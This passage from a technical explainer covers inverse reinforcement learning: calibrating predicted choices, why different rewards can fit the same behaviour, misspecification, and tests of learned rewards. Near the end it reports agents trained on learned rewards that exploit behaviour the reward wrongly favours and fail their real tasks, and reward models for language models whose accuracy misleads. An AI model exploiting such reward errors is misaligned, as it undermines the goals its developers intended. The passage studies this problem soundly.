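The simplest repair is to multiply all rewards by the scale s that best fits validation trips, as one can for margin costs. This is temperature scaling, with a temperature of 1/s. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) points out that this scaling leaves the most likely choice unchanged. In MaxEnt, that holds for whole paths, but the most likely next turn can change because a lower scale gives more weight to roads with many good continuations. The soft values also don't change in proportion to s, so the model needs a new backward pass for each scale.

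A MaxEnt model fitted without a penalty already has the best scale for its training trips. Rescaling can still help if the model has overfitted or if a penalty has made its weights too small.

A single scale can't correct every error. In the example with 1,000 turns, suppose the probabilities come from the exponential formula and the routes don't branch again after the junction. A scale of 0.755 changes 0.9 to the correct 0.84, but it also changes 0.7 to 0.65, which is wrong if drivers took those exits 70% of the time.

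*Rewarding DINO* (2026) trains a model to learn rewards for robot tasks from images, and uses the difference between two rewards to predict the probability that one state is better than the other. With one fitted temperature, the ECE was 0.043. Isotonic regression, which can fit any curve that never decreases, reduced it to 0.001. Such a flexible curve can match the observed frequencies almost exactly, so a fair test has to use pairs that were not used to fit it.

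A model with better likelihood can have worse calibration. *When to Act* (2026) predicts people's next action for an assistive robot. Temperature scaling reduced log-loss from 2.73 to 2.22 and gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.071. Platt scaling, which fits an offset as well as a scale, reduced log-loss further, to 2.06, but had a higher ECE of 0.085.

For continuous forecasts, the equivalent repair is to rescale the spread. In *Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion*, Xue, Kam and colleagues (2026) used held-out data to fit a separate scaling factor for each time step of their pedestrian forecasts. In one of four test settings, the average log-loss per trajectory improved from −49.7 to −60.6, and the standard deviation of the loss fell from 34.1 to 11.0. In another, the average loss hardly changed, from −52.1 to −52.2. The correction probably helped most with a minority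 of very poor forecasts. These scores don't measure coverage, so they don't show how well calibrated the rescaled forecasts are.

### Adjusting the scale for each person

A robot can also adjust the reward scale while it watches someone. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018) uses a noisily rational model, in which people are exponentially more likely to choose better actions. The scale usually represents how rational the person is, but the paper treats it as the robot's confidence in the model, since a person may seem irrational only because the model lacks some feature they care about.

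*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea with a list of possible goals and, in its example, scales of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.5. Suppose these scales are equally likely at first, the goal is known, and a person chooses between two directions whose values differ by 2. The model gives the better direction a probability of 74%. If the person takes the worse one, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the lowest scale from 33% to 59%, and the next forecast for the better direction falls to 64%.

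The forecast therefore becomes less confident soon after a person does something unexpected. This adjustment is quicker than refitting the model on validation data, but it ensures calibration only if one of the listed scales and goals describes the person well and the initial probabilities are right. A person who walks around a puddle that the robot can't detect isn't choosing at random, and no scale will predict the detour.

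### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past errors to set the size of a prediction region, and works with any forecasting method. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026) applies it to moving obstacles around a robot. The researcher collects n forecast errors from trajectories not used in training and sorts them from smallest to largest. For 90% coverage, the radius is the error in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 99 errors, this is the 90th smallest.

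*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) justifies this with an argument about ranks. If the error of a new forecast and the 99 old errors are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely, the new error is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds even if the forecasts are poor or the errors aren't Gaussian.

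Exchangeability can fail if the researcher collects the errors on quiet mornings and the robot operates at rush hour, or if people react to the robot. Ordinary calibration also gets worse in new places. When Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues trained one network on three locations and tested it on the fourth, its average coverage gap was 0.196, compared with 0.109 when training and test data came from the same location.

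Even when errors are exchangeable, the guarantee holds only on average across situations, as *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) stresses. If five sixths of forecasts concern open squares and the rest concern crowds, coverage of 98% in squares and 50% in crowds still averages 90%.

The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. With a single set of 99 independent errors, the true coverage typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points. With 999 errors, it typically differs by about 1 point. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tested this on vehicle forecasts with 1,000 random divisions of the data. The standard method reached 90% coverage on average, but its coverage was below 90% with too many of the individual calibration sets. Methods designed to reach 90% coverage with at least nine in ten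 calibration sets did so.

*Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) reports that the conformal step brought coverage on highway forecasts close to its 95% target for both models tested. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues object that such corrections need extra data and don't improve the underlying forecast. The standard method gives every forecast at a given time step the same radius, so the region is too large for someone walking steadily and too small for someone about to turn.

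To cover all 12 steps of a trajectory with 90% probability, a researcher can divide the allowed 10% error among the steps, so that each step's region misses at most 0.83% of the time. This works regardless of how the errors are related, but it needs at least 119 calibration trajectories and larger regions. For a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the radius grows from 1.07 to 1.55 m. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) gets smaller regions by calculating one score per trajectory. One such score is the largest error at any step, after dividing each error by its typical size.

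The method also works for routes. *Compact Conformal Subgraphs* (2026) constructs sets of plausible routes that contain the driver's actual route with a chosen probability. With a MaxEnt model, one could rank routes by probability and use calibration trips to decide how many of the top routes to include. In the earlier example, nine of the ten held-out trips followed route 1 or 2. *Conformal Inverse Optimization* (2024) instead learns a set of possible costs from drivers' paths. With high probability, this set contains costs that make a future driver's path optimal.

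## What a good predictive score says about the reward

A model that scores well on held-out trips gives probabilities close to the true ones, at least for trips like those in the test. To conclude that its reward is what drivers want, a researcher also has to assume that no other reward gives the same probabilities, that drivers act on their wants according to the model's choice rule, and that they would want the same things on other roads. Any of these assumptions can be false without lowering the score.

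A good score shows that people behave almost as well as possible by the standard of the learned reward. We measure how well drivers do by adding the average reward of their paths to the entropy of their choices. MaxEnt probabilities maximize this sum, and the maximum is ln Z. In the ten-trip example, drivers with true probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 have an average reward of −10.6 and an entropy of 0.898, for a sum of −9.702. The maximum is −9.651. The difference of 0.051 equals the part of the log-loss that came from the model's errors. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) proves a general version of this equality. A good score doesn't show that acting on the learned reward in a different place would suit people by their own standard.

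### Different rewards, identical scores

We can give every place on the map a number, called its potential, and add to the reward of each stretch of road the potential at its end minus the potential at its start. The intermediate potentials along a path cancel, just as the soft values do, so every path from A to B gains the same amount.

In the network with junction J, suppose J has a potential of 5, and A and B have a potential of zero. The reward for driving from A to J changes from −4 to 1, and the rewards for the two roads from J to B change from −6 and −7 to −11 and −12. The three routes still have total rewards of −10, −11 and −13, so every probability stays the same, but anyone reading the new reward would conclude that drivers enjoy the road from A to J.

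Cao and colleagues prove how much freedom this leaves. They work with discounted problems that never end. For a road trip, their formula becomes

reward of the action = ln P(action) + V(current state) − V(next state)

The researcher can choose any soft values V that are zero at the destination, and the formula gives the one reward that has those values and produces the observed probabilities. This freedom exists because the reward consists of nk numbers when there are n states with k actions in each. The probabilities add up to one in each state, so they supply only n(k − 1) numbers and leave n free. If every V is set to zero, the reward of each turn is the logarithm of its probability, so it only records how often drivers take that turn.

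A weighted sum of features usually can't represent a potential, since the reward for a highway mile can't depend on where the highway leads. Adding a separate weight for each direction of each road segment makes this possible, and the penalty on large weights then determines which potential the model learns. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) narrows the choice with assumptions about the reward's structure, such as sparsity (most of its entries are zero).

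When chance affects the result of an action, reward can also be moved between the possible results without changing the predictions, as long as the average stays the same. In the earlier example, a mountain pass has a reward of −1 when open and −101 when closed, and it is closed half the time. A reward of −51 whether it is open or closed gives the same predictions under the causal entropy model. If snowploughs then keep the pass open all winter, the model predicts under the original reward that 88% of drivers will take it instead of the valley road, which has a reward of −3, but under the other reward it predicts that practically nobody will. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, cite a proof that potentials and moving reward between results in this way are the only changes that never affect the model's predictions.

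Features that always occur together cause a different problem. Suppose every motorway in a region charges a toll. The trips determine the total penalty for a tolled motorway mile, say 1, but not how much of it comes from the motorway and how much from the toll. On the old map, drivers choose between six miles of tolled motorway, with a penalty of 6, and four miles of street, with a penalty of 8. Then a free motorway opens between two other towns. Drivers there can take six miles of tolled motorway or eight miles of free motorway, and 73% take the free one.

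| Cost per motorway mile | Cost per tolled mile | Old map: predicted share on motorway | New map: predicted share on free road | Score on new map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 88% | 12% | −1.59 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 88% | 50% | −0.69 |
| 0.625 | 0.375 | 88% | 73% | −0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 88% | 88% | −0.67 |

No number of trips on the old map could distinguish these rewards, because each road on it has the same value under all of them. Training with a penalty on squared weights would return weights of 0.5 and 0.5, but only because an even split has the smallest sum of squares.

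The same thing happens in CoinRun, a video game that *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives as an example. The coin is always on the right, so an agent can learn to run right instead of to get the coin.

### Caring little or erring often

From observed trips, we can infer only the product of the reward scale and the reward. Suppose two commuters each take the slower of two routes on 27% of mornings. The first barely minds the delay, which lowers the reward by 1 unit, and has a reward scale of 1. The second minds it ten times as much but misjudges the traffic so often that the scale is 0.1. The product is 1 for both, so the model makes the same predictions for them on any map.

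The difference matters for helping the two commuters. An app that always sent them the faster way would save the second commuter an average of 2.7 units a day but the first only 0.27, or nothing if the first has hidden reasons for choosing the slower way. Pooling drivers with opposite tastes also lowers the fitted scale, even if each driver chooses consistently.

Including a price among the features helps only partly. The ratio of the time weight to the price weight shows how much a driver would pay to save a minute, but not how much the money or the minute matters to them. Cao and colleagues' theorems don't settle this either, because they assume the researcher already knows the scale.

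*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes the more direct approach of observing people on tasks whose rewards are known. A researcher could pay commuters for every minute they save on a test trip and count how often they still take the slower route. This would measure their error rate if they are no more careful on the test than on an ordinary morning.

### When the assumed behaviour is wrong

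In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop the assumption that the researcher knows how people choose. They call whatever turns a person's reward into behaviour a "planner", and prove that any reward can explain any behaviour if the planner is unrestricted, because the planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour. A driver who takes route 1 every day may want a quick trip and be good at finding one, may want a slow trip and always pick the quickest route by mistake, or may have no preference and drive by habit.

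Armstrong and Mindermann show that picking the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both planner and reward. The explanation by habit is about as short as any, because every other explanation also has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the length. These results hold for any programming language that can express such operations briefly. They also argue, but don't prove, that the explanation most people would find reasonable is longer, because it has to describe human biases in detail.

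Observing the driver in more cities may not help, because a planner that reverses the reward can do so in every city. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that researchers need assumptions about what counts as rational, which they can't get from observation. In practice, though, nobody fits an unrestricted planner to taxi trips. MaxEnt fixes the planner in advance, which also fixes the sign of the reward. The more practical worry is that this planner doesn't match how the driver chooses routes.

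Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which mistakes are harmless, meaning that the learned reward still ranks all possible ways of behaving in the right order. For the causal entropy model and the action-based model, the only harmless mistake is a wrong reward scale. If only the best behaviour matters, the action-based model works for any person who chooses the best action more often than any other in every state. A model that assumes people always choose the best action tolerates no mistakes.

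Their 2024 paper shows that, in the worst case, even a tiny mistake about how much people discount the future, or about where actions lead, can produce a reward that ranks behaviour very differently from the true one. It also proves that almost identical behaviour can come from very different rewards. For example, if two routes differ in reward by 0.01, drivers take the higher-reward route 50.25% of the time, and they would take that route 49.75% of the time if the rewards were swapped. It would take about 60,000 trips to make the right reward 20 times as probable as the reversed one. The mistake hardly matters for these two routes, but a weight with the wrong sign could matter a great deal on a much longer trip.

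These are worst cases over all possible rewards. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the reward, for example to a few features, may exclude the bad ones, as long as it doesn't also exclude the true one. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) also construct small biases that cause large errors in the inferred reward, but they prove that under certain assumptions the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of behaviour. Skalse and Abate object that this requires a single best-fitting reward, which often doesn't exist in practice. The toll example has no single best fit on the old map.

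Ordinary human limitations can also lead a model to infer the wrong reward. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person on a grid who can see only a few steps ahead and so walks to a nearby reward instead of a better one further away. A model that assumes noisy rationality infers that the nearby reward is almost as good. In the paper's simulations, the inferred reward was far less accurate when the model assumed noisy rationality than when it described the person's irrationality correctly.

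Mistakes about the available options, such as a map that still shows a closed motorway as open, have a similar effect. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) finds that in the most extreme case, such a mistake moves the inference strongly towards the opposite of the true reward.

### Testing on changed roads

Many wrong rewards stop predicting well when something changes, as the toll example shows. Predicting the effects of change is also a main reason for wanting a reward, since a model that only reproduces past behaviour has no basis for such predictions. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark's tax on new cars, which has been very high for so long that past data give little evidence of what a cut would do. Economists estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and used them to simulate other tax rates.

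Cao and colleagues prove that people's exact choice probabilities in two environments can determine the reward up to a constant. This holds if the same reward guides people in both environments, and the environments differ sufficiently in where actions lead or in how much people discount the future. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three environments and covers two people who differ only in how much they discount the future.

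Closing a road removes some actions but doesn't change where the others lead, so it doesn't meet Cao and colleagues' condition. Any potential that fitted the old trips also fits the new ones. New destinations don't help detect a potential either, because it shifts the total reward of all paths to a new destination equally. In principle, even the reward that restates drivers' habits on the way to B would correctly predict trips that avoid B and end elsewhere. But this requires exact probabilities for every turn, including very rare ones. Real data contain few rare turns, so trips to new destinations are still a useful test.

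When the probabilities are only approximate, two environments that barely differ are of little help. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct a case in which a person's actions have almost no effect on what happens next. The person therefore chooses almost at random in both environments, and the true reward with its sign reversed explains those choices almost perfectly. In a third environment, where actions have more effect, acting on the reversed reward gives poor results.

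They also tested this on a grid where wind sometimes pushes the agent off course. They learned a reward from one agent in a north wind and another in an east wind, then used it in a south wind and in a calm world with the controls rearranged. Stronger training winds made the two training environments differ more, and the learned reward then worked better in the new ones.

The pedestrian rewards passed tests of this kind in a second scene, and the Google Maps rewards did so in other cities. How informative such a result is depends on how the places differ. If every motorway in both cities charges a toll, we still can't tell whether drivers are avoiding motorways or tolls. A bad score on a changed map doesn't prove the reward wrong either, since drivers may not yet have heard about the free motorway.

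Tests of route choice can't resolve some ambiguities in the reward. They can't separate its scale from the strength of people's preferences, and a reversed reward with a reversed planner predicts the same routes everywhere. They also can't detect potentials, but these matter only when someone uses the reward to compare trips with different endpoints. For example, if a researcher uses it to predict whether people will shop at J or at B, the potential of 5 at J multiplies the predicted odds of shopping at J by e⁵, or about 148. Data on people's destinations would reveal this error, unless the model also fits a separate attraction for each destination, which could cancel it.

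### Comparing rewards directly

If the true reward is known, as in a simulation, a researcher can measure how far the learned reward is from it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the error in imitating behaviour separately from the error in the reward's parameters. But the straight-line distance between two rewards is a poor measure because it counts differences that don't affect behaviour.

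*STARC* (2023) describes a family of distances that avoid this. In the version that Skalse and Abate use, the calculation has three steps:

1. Among all the rewards that differ from the given one only by a potential or by reshuffling over chance results, take the smallest.
2. Divide it by its length, which removes the scale.
3. Do the same for the other reward, and take half the straight-line distance between the two results.

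The distance is 0 if both rewards rank all behaviour in the same order and 1 if the orders are opposite. The table applies this distance to a single choice among three routes whose true costs are 10, 11 and 13. The log-likelihood is the expected score if drivers choose routes with the MaxEnt probabilities for the true costs.

| Learned costs | Log-likelihood | Straight-line distance | STARC distance |
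|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 11, 13 | −0.714 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 3 | −0.714 | 17.3 | 0 |
| 20, 22, 26 | −0.859 | 19.7 | 0 |
| 10, 13, 11 | −1.163 | 2.8 | 0.65 |

Doubling the costs lowers the log-likelihood, as a forecaster would want, but does not affect the STARC distance, because the ranking is still right. The two measures differ much more in the example with a cost difference of 0.01, where the reversed reward has almost the same log-likelihood as the true one but a STARC distance of 1.

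*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced an older distance, EPIC, which doesn't depend on where actions lead. In that paper's experiments, EPIC predicted how well agents would do when they acted on a learned reward, even in new environments. STARC distances, which take into account where actions lead, tracked the worst-case loss more closely in experiments. Because of this dependence, all four rewards in the toll table have a STARC distance of zero on the old map, so the researcher has to calculate the distance for the map on which someone will use the reward.

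For real drivers, there is no true reward to compare the learned one with. A researcher can still fit the model several times, on different trips or from different starting weights, and measure the distances between the learned rewards. Large distances between rewards with similar scores would show that the trips don't determine the reward, though small distances wouldn't prove that the learned rewards are right.

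With animals, a physical measurement can sometimes take the place of the true reward. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared a reward inferred from mouse movements with recordings of dopamine, a brain chemical that carries reward-related signals. The correlation was around 0.3, so the inferred reward accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in dopamine. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) reports strong agreement with reference maps of what mice want, but it took some of these maps from an earlier study and drew others by hand, so none of them is a direct measurement.

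### Acting on the learned reward

Another test is to train an agent to maximise the learned reward and judge what it does. This checks the reward on behaviour that the original data may not contain.

Training on learned rewards has worked well in some recent papers. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) trained agents on its learned rewards in simulated maze and kitchen tasks, and they had the best or nearly the best results in most settings. For two harder tasks, it checked only whether the reward distinguished good trajectories from bad ones. *IR³* (2026) inferred a trained language model's reward from its behaviour, then trained another model on the inferred reward. The second model recovered 96–99% of the first one's gains, measured by the original reward. This is a favourable case, because the first model had been trained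 to maximise a reward. Even so, the paper warns that a close correlation between two rewards doesn't guarantee such a result, since they may differ where it affects training most.

In other experiments, rewards that predicted choices well still led to bad behaviour. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) learned rewards from choices between pairs of trajectories. The rewards predicted held-out choices about as accurately as the training ones, but agents trained on these rewards did very badly by the true reward and seldom completed their tasks. The agents failed because they had found behaviour that the learned reward wrongly favoured, not because they were poorly trained.

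Developers of language models face the same problem with reward models, which learn from people's choices between pairs of answers. The usual test is ranking accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model gives the preferred answer the highest reward. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared scores on such tests with the performance of language models trained with each reward model. In one group of eight strong reward models, the benchmark scores ranged from 55.5 to 68.5, but the trained language models all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The best language model was trained with the reward model that had the lowest benchmark score. Eight models are too few to establish a negative relationship, and the benchmark may be better at separating good reward models from bad ones than at ranking the good ones.

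Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, explain part of the mismatch. Ranking accuracy counts all errors equally, but their effects on training differ. A wrong reward for an answer that the language model almost never gives has little effect. Rewarding a mediocre answer too little can even help, because it keeps the model from settling on that answer before it finds a better one. Measures that account for these differences usually predicted training results better than ranking accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

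These preference studies used accuracy instead of log-likelihood. But log-likelihood would have used the same held-out comparisons, and training can lead an agent to behaviour that none of those comparisons include.
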